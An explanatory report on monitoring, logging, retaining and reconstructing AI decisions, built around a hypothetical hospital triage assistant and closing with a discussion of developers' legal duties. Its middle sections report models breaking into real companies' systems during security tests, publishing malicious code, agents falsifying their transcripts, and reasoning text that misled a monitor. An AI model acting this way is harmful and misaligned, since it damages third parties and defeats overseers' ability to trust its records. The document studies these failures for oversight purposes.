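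A fault can also be severe for a few callers but barely change the overall miss rate. Suppose 50 callers a day speak through an interpreter, and an update raises the miss rate among them from 1% to 10%. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.45%. The alarm would sound on about 7% of days, which staff could easily mistake for chance. Dolin and colleagues note that averages can hide a decline in particular groups of patients. If the nurses re-rated all 50 interpreter calls each day, which takes two and a half hours, and raised an alarm at three misses, they would catch the fault on 89% of days. But they would first have to suspect a problem in that group, and there are many groups.

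Some rare faults are easier to find because a program can recognize them. The specification forbids the assistant from giving treatment advice. If it told one caller in 10,000 how many painkillers to take, there would be a case about every ten days, and the random audit would find one about every 50 days. A program that searched every transcript for drug doses could find each case the same night.

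Random audits suit common faults that only a nurse can recognize, while scans suit faults that are obvious in the text, even if they are rare. A fault that is both rare and hard to recognize would probably go unnoticed until a patient or a doctor reported it.

### How much monitoring happens

AI systems are probably not monitored much after release, at least in health care. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The figure covers only makers' plans. Hospitals may monitor tools on their own initiative, and makers with plans may not have carried them out.

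Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 companies that train large models. Six clearly described monitoring their models' outputs, and the other five mentioned it only vaguely or without operational detail. Companies may do more than they publish, as Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge, but outsiders have little means of checking. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition added new questions and new companies. The use and impact of models after release were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

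Rao and colleagues drew on workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 publications. Their report does not measure how many organisations monitor their systems, but the opinions it records help explain why some might not. Participants agreed that monitoring was necessary, but complained of missing standards, high costs, a shortage of qualified staff and pressure to release products quickly. One said it was unclear what anyone was supposed to do after finding an anomaly. Another thought that developers would not build monitoring features unless customers wanted to pay for them.

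In the triage case, the hospital group would pay for the audit's 10 nurse-hours a day. The lab's update made the audit necessary, but the lab would pay nothing unless a contract or a court required it to.

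## Logs: what must be recorded, for how long and at what cost

The nurses' audit in the triage case needs call recordings, and the software firm's chart needs the assistant's ratings. If nobody has kept these records, an engineer who starts work on day 60, when the doctor notices the problem, can rely only on the memories of callers and staff.

### What a useful log holds

For each call, a log of the triage assistant should contain these items:

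| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Input | The caller's words, and ideally the recording, which would reveal whether the assistant misheard |
| Standing instructions | The firm can change these while the model stays the same, so the log needs the text in force during the call |
| Model version and settings | These date any change to the model and let an engineer run the same version again |
| Retrieved documents | The assistant may have followed an outdated medical guideline. A file name is not enough, because somebody may have edited the file since |
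| Tool calls and results | These show what the assistant asked other programs to do, such as find a patient's record, and what came back |
| Reasoning text | Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can help an engineer find where a mistake began |
| Output | The rating, and the words the caller heard |
| Human approvals | The name of any nurse who confirmed or changed the rating, and what she could see when she did |
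| Timestamps and call number | These put events in order and connect the call to a patient |

Logs can easily fail to show which model version was used. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It has one field for the model that the software requested and another for the model that answered. The software firm may request the lab's model by a general name, which the lab redirects to its newest version. The first field would then stay the same all year, and only the second would change on the day of the update. An engineer could use the second field to count the misses for each version and see them rise at the switch. However, the firm can record only what the lab tells it.

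A log also has to be linked to what happened afterwards. Without that link, Kainan and Hershman write, a transcript is "only a pile of logs". For example, they would link a change to a program to every AI session that contributed to it. In the triage case, the outcome is in the hospital's medical records. Without a call number that the hospital can match to a patient, the firm would have 60,000 transcripts and no way to find the 48 calls that ended in serious injury. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company, and their paper describes a design but reports no results from using it.

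Approvals matter most when a system can spend money or make commitments. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. His instruction doesn't settle whether he authorised the sponsorship, so Yao would have a court check the log for a point where the agent described the payment and the man accepted it. The log should therefore record what a person approved, because a "yes" alone doesn't show what it referred to.

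Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report on AI safety, also want agents' logs to capture rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. An agent can write down a plan it dropped. Influence is much harder to record, because the log can show that the assistant opened a guideline but not how much the guideline affected the rating.

### Three levels of detail

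The simplest log keeps only inputs and outputs. A fuller log keeps every action, including documents, tool calls and reasoning text. The most detailed log would also keep the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word).

Suppose a system handles 1,000 triage calls a day, each call uses 5,000 tokens, and each token takes 4 bytes to store. The text then takes up 1,000 × 5,000 × 4 = 20 million bytes, or 20 MB, a day. If documents, tool results and reasoning add 20,000 tokens a call, the total is 100 MB a day.

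An illustrative model with 80 layers, each producing 8,000 values per token at 2 bytes a value, would generate 80 × 8,000 × 2 bytes = 1.28 MB of activations per token. The 5 million tokens of conversation in a day would produce 6.4 TB.

| Level of detail | Per call | Per day | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 20 KB | 20 MB | 3.7 GB |
| Every action | 100 KB | 100 MB | 18 GB |
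| Activations, for the conversation only | 6.4 GB | 6.4 TB | 1,170 TB |

If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping six months of activations would cost about $23,000 a month, while keeping six months of records of every action would cost less than 40 cents a month. A three-minute call recorded at ordinary telephone quality takes about 1.4 MB, so six months of recordings would fill 260 GB and cost about $5 a month. The firm would spend far more on protecting and searching these records than on storing them.

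The firm should log every action. Inputs and outputs would be enough for the nurses' audit, but they would not show whether a missed call resulted from an outdated guideline or a failed search for the patient's record.

The firm rarely needs to store activations. They depend on the model's parameters and the text it processes, so the lab can recompute them if the firm has the text and the lab still has the exact version of the model. The results will be the same apart from small rounding differences between machines. For the 48 calls that ended in serious injury, the activations would fill about 310 GB, which fits on a laptop.

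Asking the model the same question again is less reliable, because most models choose each word partly at random. The engineer instead feeds in the stored answer along with the question, so that the model processes the words it produced that day.

This method works only if the lab keeps old versions of the model. A model of the illustrative size, roughly 70 billion parameters, would fill about 140 GB, as much as half an hour of activations from the triage line, so storage is not a good reason to delete it. The method also requires the complete text, including the reasoning, which some developers show customers only in summary. If the lab deleted the full reasoning after 30 days, it would have none from the first month of the fault by the time the doctor noticed. Recomputing would also fail for a system that kept learning from its callers, unless somebody saved a copy of each state it passed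 through.

### How to make tampering visible

After the injuries come to light, the software firm has a motive to edit its log, and a hash chain lets others detect edits. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. If the function is secure, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash.

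1. When the first call ends, the program stores its record and computes the record's hash, h₁.
2. When the second call ends, the program joins h₁ to the new record and computes the hash of both, h₂. It continues in this way, so that each hash depends on the whole log up to that point: hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁).
3. At midnight, the firm sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as the hospital group's auditor.
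4. If there is a dispute, an expert recomputes the chain from the stored records and compares the result with the auditor's copy.

Suppose that on day 61 an engineer changes a day-1 rating to "urgent". That changes the entry's hash and every later hash. The engineer can recompute all 60,000 in seconds, and the chain will look intact, but he can't change the hashes that the auditor received on the previous 60 nights. An outsider is therefore essential, and keeping the hashes is easy because a standard hash takes 32 bytes.

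Bengio and colleagues describe a framework from IBM as making logs "tamper-proof". "Tamper-evident", which they use elsewhere, is more accurate, because the firm can still delete the log, and the auditor's hashes would prove only that it once existed. The chain also doesn't show that the entries were true or complete when they were recorded. Kainan and Hershman make the same point about digital signatures, which their format uses. If the program skipped some calls, the chain would still be consistent without them. To check for gaps, the hospital could compare the number of entries with the phone company's count of calls.

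A simple chain makes lawful deletion awkward, because the expert cannot recompute it once a patient's transcript has gone. The firm can solve this by putting only the hash of each transcript into the chain and keeping the hash when it deletes the transcript. It should also add a random number to each transcript before hashing it, and delete the number along with the transcript. Otherwise someone could guess what a caller had said and test the guess against the hash.

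### How long to keep it

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems begin to apply, deployers of such systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The triage assistant would probably count as high-risk. Providers have the same minimum, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. The period must also suit the system's intended purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems.

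Six months would be enough in the triage case as described, because the doctor notices the fault on day 60. If she noticed it on day 250, a firm that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the records of the fault's first two months and of every call before the update. Nobody could then use the log to show that the assistant had once missed only 1 call in 100.

Patients have much longer to sue. In England and Wales, they generally have three years from the injury or from when they learned of it. For a child, the three years begin at age 18, so if the assistant missed an urgent call about a two-year-old, the claim could come 19 years later. Under the EU's new product liability directive, the limit is generally three years from when the person learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product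 reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

Keeping the full text of every action for 19 years would be a security risk, even though it would take about 700 GB, which fits on one ordinary drive. That drive would hold about seven million conversations in which people described their symptoms to a hospital, and anyone who stole it would have all of them. Bengio and colleagues note that Google's security framework treats agents' logs as a target that needs its own protection from attackers.

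Data protection law also limits how long an organisation can keep such a drive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires, and it gives health data extra protection. People can ask for erasure, but an organisation can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims. That exception is harder to rely on for 60,000 callers when only a few dozen are likely to sue. The AI Act does not settle the conflict, because its six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the minimum a "legal baseline" for deciding when to delete. The minimum is a much weaker reason to keep logs for ten years than for six months.

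A reasonable compromise is to keep different parts of each record for different periods. The hospital group could keep full records for a year, then keep only the call number, time, model version, rating and hash for ten years. At about 100 bytes a call, the short records would take up less than 400 MB and would still show the drop in urgent ratings when the new version arrived.

The short record would not help an individual patient much, because it would not show that she had mentioned chest pain. So the hospital should keep the full record of any call that a patient complained about or that came shortly before an emergency admission. That would probably cover most of the 48 serious injuries. As soon as anyone suspects a fault, the hospital should stop deleting any records until it knows which calls matter.

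### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can override a company's deletion schedule, as one did with OpenAI's in The New York Times' copyright suit. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs, which could show how the chatbot used their articles.

Ona Wang, the judge in charge of evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In January 2025, she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats of users who had requested deletion. OpenAI objected, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May, it still had not said whether it would set those chats aside without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete,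 even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention. If the triage firm had been using the API that summer without a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI would have had to keep hospital patients' calls because of an unrelated dispute about newspaper articles.

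On 26 June, district judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The two sides then agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts connected to almost 90 websites that the news organisations had named, wherever those accounts were located.

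In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing that it had tools to search them (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In August, OpenAI denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). By early November, the court had not yet ruled on the copyright claims (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

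Stored chats can also become public. On 3 December 2026, a judge in California ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs, which OpenAI had asked to keep sealed. HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case* reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. The ruling is weak evidence of how courts would treat ordinary users' logs, because the shooter is dead and the public interest is obvious. But a hospital that keeps its callers' transcripts should assume that a court may read some of them.

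### Who should hold the log

The AI Act requires each party to keep only the logs it controls, so a system's records may end up split among several parties. Yao would give the duty to whichever of the developer or deployer controls the recording. Bengio and colleagues would have the agent's developer build the logging system and the deployer protect the logs and act on them.

In the triage case, the software firm should write the log, because it puts together the instructions, retrieved documents and caller's words, sends them to the model and receives the answer. The lab sees much of this text but has many other customers and reasons to delete it quickly. The firm would also struggle to get the records from the lab in a dispute. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work with a bank, describes how hard it is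 for companies that build on another company's model to get the technical information they need to show that they comply with the Act.

The hospital group should hold the long-term copy because it already keeps the patients' medical records and patients would naturally turn to it. A small software firm may no longer exist when a child who was two at the time of the call comes of age. But the hospital could also be a defendant, so neither it nor the firm should be the only one with the nightly hashes. An auditor or insurer could keep them without seeing any transcripts. The lab should keep each version of the model, and the dates it was in service, for as long as patients can sue.

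The developer of a chat product such as ChatGPT usually has the only full log. Bengio and colleagues point to an OpenAI proposal to give users a ledger of an agent's actions that they could check. The ledger would help a user in a dispute with the company, but people harmed by a user, as in Tumbler Ridge, would still depend on the company's log.

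## Reconstruction: whether a log explains a decision

Suppose everyone in the triage case kept good records. The software firm has a full log, the hospital group has the recordings, and the lab can still run every version of its model. On day 61, an engineer at the software firm opens the record of one call. A woman says her chest has felt tight since lunch. The assistant asks two questions, rates the call as not urgent and tells her a nurse will ring the next day, but she has a heart attack that night.

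Her family asks for an explanation. They may want to know what the assistant did, why it did it, or whether it would have put her through if something had been different, such as the model version. The engineer needs different records and tests to answer each question.

| Question | Records | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Recording, output, actions, times, model version | Compare the log with records that someone else keeps |
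| Why did it do that? | The same, plus instructions, retrieved documents, reasoning text and the stored model | Change the stated reason and see whether the output changes; examine the model's activations |
| Would it have acted otherwise? | The complete text that the model processed, and a working copy of each version | Change one thing, re-run many times and count the results |

She can settle what happened in a few minutes by listening to the recording. The log also contains the assistant's reasoning text: "Mild discomfort after a meal, no warning signs." She can't tell from the log whether the model would have given the same rating without that reason, even though the text appears to explain the rating in plain English and was produced before it.

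In 2026, Anthropic had to revise its explanation of several serious incidents even though it had transcripts of them, including the models' reasoning text.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

The incidents happened in security exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, the machines could reach the internet, and some models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three models did. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside machines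 installed it. An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 24 July, Anthropic had found all three incidents among 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

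The evidence had been in the transcripts for up to three months, and finding it took a day. Anthropic said real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped find the problem sooner. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The July review had also missed an incident, because the AI agent Anthropic used to find runs with internet access overlooked some of them. Staff came across the missed runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. One contained a break-in from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, for Claude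 to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, it would have had no record of the January incident by August.

Even with full transcripts, Anthropic got some of the facts wrong at first. A single run could involve about 2,000 actions. In September the company reported that the internal research model had entered several neighbouring systems, then corrected this to one because the model had tried to enter several but succeeded only once. The correction changed which neighbouring companies counted as victims.

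A system that writes its own transcript can also falsify it. In the OpenAI incident, some agents found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated, found such falsification in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. An investigator therefore needs a second record that the system cannot reach, such as a network provider's record of traffic. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents.

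### The explanation in July and in September

Anthropic's July explanation relied on the models' reasoning text, which often described the real internet as part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the false statement about internet access had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make models behave as their developers intend. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was a real company.

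By the end of August, Anthropic thought the models might have interpreted the evidence so as to keep believing they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic called the reasoning biased and the behaviour reckless, and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The change affects who is to blame. If the models acted sensibly on false information, the people who set up the exercise are mostly at fault. If the models dismissed good evidence, the developer is also at fault for how it trained them.

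The transcripts of the three July incidents were the same in both months, but by September Anthropic had run experiments on them. In one, it showed each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received during its run to a fresh copy of the model, on its own. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning text had clearly described only 1% of its actions as involving a real system. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

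That gap probably overstates the bias. Mythos 5 had read Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access, which would make it more likely to mistake real systems for simulated ones. The fresh copies had not read it. But the assurance does not explain why the reasoning changed during the run.

Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points, asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems, and recorded the answers. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of the answers that they might. About 180 actions later the figure was around 15%, and by the time the model published the package it was close to zero, although the evidence that the systems were real had grown stronger.

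The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not see, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When researchers asked why the model was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

### Re-running a decision with one thing changed

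Asking a model why it made a decision produces another explanation as doubtful as the reasons in the log. An investigator can instead edit the transcript just before the decision, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it makes the same decision. If the stated reason was the real one, removing it should change that frequency.

Anthropic did this with the three incidents from July:

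| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | The reasoning said the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but about 45% of runs went ahead either way |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the target was on the public internet | No run went ahead by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated one |
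| Internal research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | The share of runs that backed off fell from 5.5% to 0% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Every run backed off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a long-established business | 67% of runs still acted on the target, against 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% of runs acted on the target, almost all of them only reading |

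Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but making that claim harder to maintain changed what it wrote far more than what it did. Only a flat statement that the target was real stopped it, so the supposed simulation was at best part of the reason for its actions. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was real but part of the exercise, and this explanation held up better. Its behavior changed greatly when there was evidence that the company had not agreed to the test, but not when there was evidence that the company was real. Both transcripts were fluent and consistent, so an investigator could not have told from reading them which explanation was better.

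Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only certain systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if three of its own turns came in between. Without a reminder it never stopped. So it continued partly because it had already started, a reason it would be unlikely to write down.

These experiments have limits, several of which Anthropic lists. The edits are artificial. Researchers could not attack the real companies again, so in the longer re-runs another Claude model invented the responses of the outside systems. The model being tested also continued from a transcript that already contained its earlier bad behaviour, which might have encouraged more of it. Other AI models graded most of the results because there were too many for people to check.

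Re-running an incident from scratch in an artificial environment avoids the problem with earlier behaviour. But if models behave differently when they recognise a test, the re-run can give the wrong answer about what they would have done in reality. In a simulated exercise run 150 times for each model, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the better behaviour.

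### What the reasoning text leaves out

Reasoning text can omit the factor that most affected a decision. Permission had a large effect on what Opus 4.7 did, yet only 1.5% of re-runs contained doubts in the reasoning about who owned the target or whether the model had permission to enter it. Anthropic accepts that models do not always put all their thinking into words.

Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations for things the model had left unsaid. Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), a tool that turns activations into a paragraph of English produced a description indicating that the systems were real, although there was no hint of this in the surrounding reasoning. Another tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found slightly more signs of words like "perhaps" than in comparable text (11.6% against 8.2%).

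The 19% is not a reliable measure of how often the model hid its real opinion, because the first tool sometimes makes things up. Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own, though they fit the other experiments. Of all its methods, the company most trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is odd after a summer in which the reasoning text had misled the company, though experience with a method is a reason to give it some weight.

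The reasoning text also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic tested, an AI model that reads transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because Mythos 5's references to a simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's incident, the reasoning helped. The monitor caught that incident only because the model had written about the harm, and it flagged nothing in the actions alone.

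An investigator should therefore read the actions and form a view of what happened before reading the reasoning. In the triage case, the engineer would listen to the woman's call and rate it herself before reading the words "mild discomfort", because those words may lead her to hear the call the same way.

AISI reached a similar view of a separate incident. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model tried to get a real developer to accept harmful code. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that telling the model its target was a real person did not reduce the rate of attacks. In its reasoning, the model often wrongly concluded that the targets were simulated. AISI warned that such errors make models harder to supervise because they make dangerous actions look harmless.

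Developers can accidentally make reasoning text less reliable. If training rewards a model based on what its reasoning says, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach models to hide their actual reasoning, but it found that it had rewarded reasoning by mistake in a fraction of training runs. It then overhauled its system in April 2026 to reduce the risk. An expert who relies on reasoning text in court should ask the developer whether this happened to the model in question, because the log would not show it.

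### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. If sᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where the sum covers all possible tokens. T is a setting called the temperature, which the lab or the software firm chooses. Suppose that at the end of the woman's call only two ratings have any real chance, with a score of 2.0 for "not urgent" and 1.6 for "urgent". At a temperature of 1, the assistant rates the call as not urgent 60% of the time. At 0.2, it does so 88% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always picks the higher score.

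Even at a temperature of zero, identical inputs can give different outputs. Computers round their results, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. Providers usually process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and all the text after that word may then be different.

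A new model version or an edited guideline can also change the output. For an agent that acts on the internet, the outside world has changed since the first run. Kainan and Hershman note that an agent given the same request again can take a different path, and conclude that its finished work cannot replace a record of the session.

Small differences can grow larger in long tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorized in 9 of 43 runs of the AISI test, or about 21%. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise three times would have had about an even chance of never seeing this happen.

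The internal research model is a clearer warning about relying on one transcript. In July, Anthropic cited the model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. In September, Anthropic let the model continue from that moment many times and found that it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The July report described the one run accurately, but the run was unusual. Anthropic adds that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step may still stop eventually if the steps are fairly independent, but it does not know whether they are.

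The number of re-runs matters too. If a behaviour occurs 5.5% of the time, an engineer who tries 20 times has a 32% chance (0.945²⁰) of never seeing it, and she might wrongly conclude that the log was false. She needs 53 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. The triage assistant is fast enough to make this easy, but some of Anthropic's runs lasted more than 30 hours.

### Causes that lie in training

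Decisions that a developer made months earlier may partly explain why its model acted as it did, and no log of the run would contain them. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on some impossible tasks where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure and not work around the obstacle. The version without this training did slightly worse in Anthropic's alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

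The company later checked this by continuing to train a half-finished Mythos 5 on a wider set of such tasks. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, was about 2.8 for that version and 4.1 for the released model. The company still found no single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in training but did not become more common as it went on, so the training did not obviously reward them.

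This kind of explanation describes people's decisions. Managers compared two versions and chose the one users would prefer, despite weak evidence that the extra training had side effects, including a tendency to laziness. A court can judge whether that choice was careful much more easily than it can interpret a network's activations. But the developer holds all the evidence, which consists of test results, saved versions and internal messages. The software firm in the triage case could log every call perfectly and never learn that the lab had made a similar choice.

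Outsiders have had limited opportunity to check Anthropic's account. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read the reasoning and dispute the interpretation, but only Anthropic can give the access needed to re-run the model or examine its activations. In September, METR agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information.

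METR's publications in October and early November deal with other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on an internal Anthropic document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is separate from its investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The September explanation therefore rests on Anthropic's tests of its own models. The company had some reason to prefer a flaw that its newer products had already reduced, although the explanation it abandoned had suited it better.

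### What "reconstructing the decision" can mean

An engineer can reconstruct a neural network's decision in the sense that they can recompute every number that led to "not urgent". Nobody can do this for a human nurse's decision. But the computation involves billions of multiplications, and nobody can yet tell from them that the model gave too much weight to lunch. Tools that translate activations into English offer clues, which need to be checked by other means.

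Lawyers and patients who ask for an explanation usually want the reason for the decision. People don't always report their reasons reliably. A nurse who sent the woman home might sincerely give a reason that she thought of afterwards, but she at least remembers the call. If the engineer asks the model why it gave the rating, the model has only the transcript to go on, and its answer may depend on how she words the question.

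The engineer can establish how likely the rating was, and what would have made it more or less likely. Suppose she re-runs the end of the woman's call 100 times on each version of the model. The version from before the update rates it as not urgent 4 times, and the new version 70 times. She then tests the stated reason by deleting the words "since lunch", and the new version rates the call as not urgent 15 times in 100. The meal mentioned in the reasoning text was therefore at least part of the reason for the rating. If the count had stayed near 70, she would have had to look for another cause, perhaps a guideline that the assistant had opened.

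The engineer can tell the family that the assistant missed the emergency, that the update made this far more likely, and that the remark about lunch contributed a lot to it. Her account would still be incomplete, because the older version might have asked the caller different questions, and nobody knows how the caller would have answered. The engineer could have another program play the caller, as Anthropic did with the outside systems, but then part of the reconstruction would be invented.

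## Whether a developer owes a duty to monitor

The engineer can now tell the family that the lab's update made the missed emergency far more likely. The family may ask why the lab noticed nothing for 60 days, and the lab may answer that nobody had asked it to look. Courts in several countries have rules about when a manufacturer must monitor the products it has sold, but they developed those rules for products such as snow blowers, fungicides and motorcycles.

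### Four premises

The argument that a developer must monitor its system after release rests on four claims:

1. Some faults appear only when people use the system.
2. The developer can detect those faults and correct them.
3. The developer profits from continued use.
4. Nobody else can do this as well.

These claims don't yet amount to a duty, because the ability to prevent harm seldom obliges anyone to act. The law professor Bryan Choi notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that in some American courts a passerby has no duty to rescue a stranger. A caller who noticed the triage assistant making mistakes and told nobody would be in much the same position. A developer differs from a passerby because it created the risk and earns money from it. The argument therefore also needs the principle that whoever profits from exposing others to a danger must take the precautions they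 can take more easily than anyone else. Few people would reject that principle for the owner of a fairground ride. It is harder to determine whether the four claims are true of AI developers.

Some faults appear only in use. If a fault affects one call in 10,000, a test on 5,000 stored calls has a 61% chance of missing it (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). But a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer could never look for such faults in all of them. Suppose 10,000 businesses build products on the model, and each product needs an audit like the hospital's, with 10 hours of skilled review a day. The developer would need 12,500 people working eight-hour days, including nurses, tax advisers and experts in Danish tenancy law.

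That calculation rules out a duty to audit every product, but not a duty to look for causes of failure that all the products share. The update that broke the triage assistant could have reached every customer at once, and so could a notice announcing it. The lab could also test the old and new versions on the same questions, and look more closely at uses it knows are common and dangerous, such as health.

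Relying on the developer to detect faults raises a privacy problem, because detection usually requires a person or a program to go through conversations. A woman who tells a hospital's AI system about chest pain has not chosen to tell the developer as well. If the law required developers to search everything their models write, they would also have to collect a large amount of data that would attract thieves.

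Some monitoring, however, doesn't require the lab to read conversations. The software firm could send the lab a daily count of urgent ratings for each version of the model, which would show a fall from 90 to 60 without revealing anyone's symptoms. The privacy objection is stronger if a customer has arranged for the lab to keep no data. That customer has taken over the monitoring and could hardly complain that the lab saw nothing. The lab would still be the only party able to repair the model, so it would have to consider any fault the customer reported.

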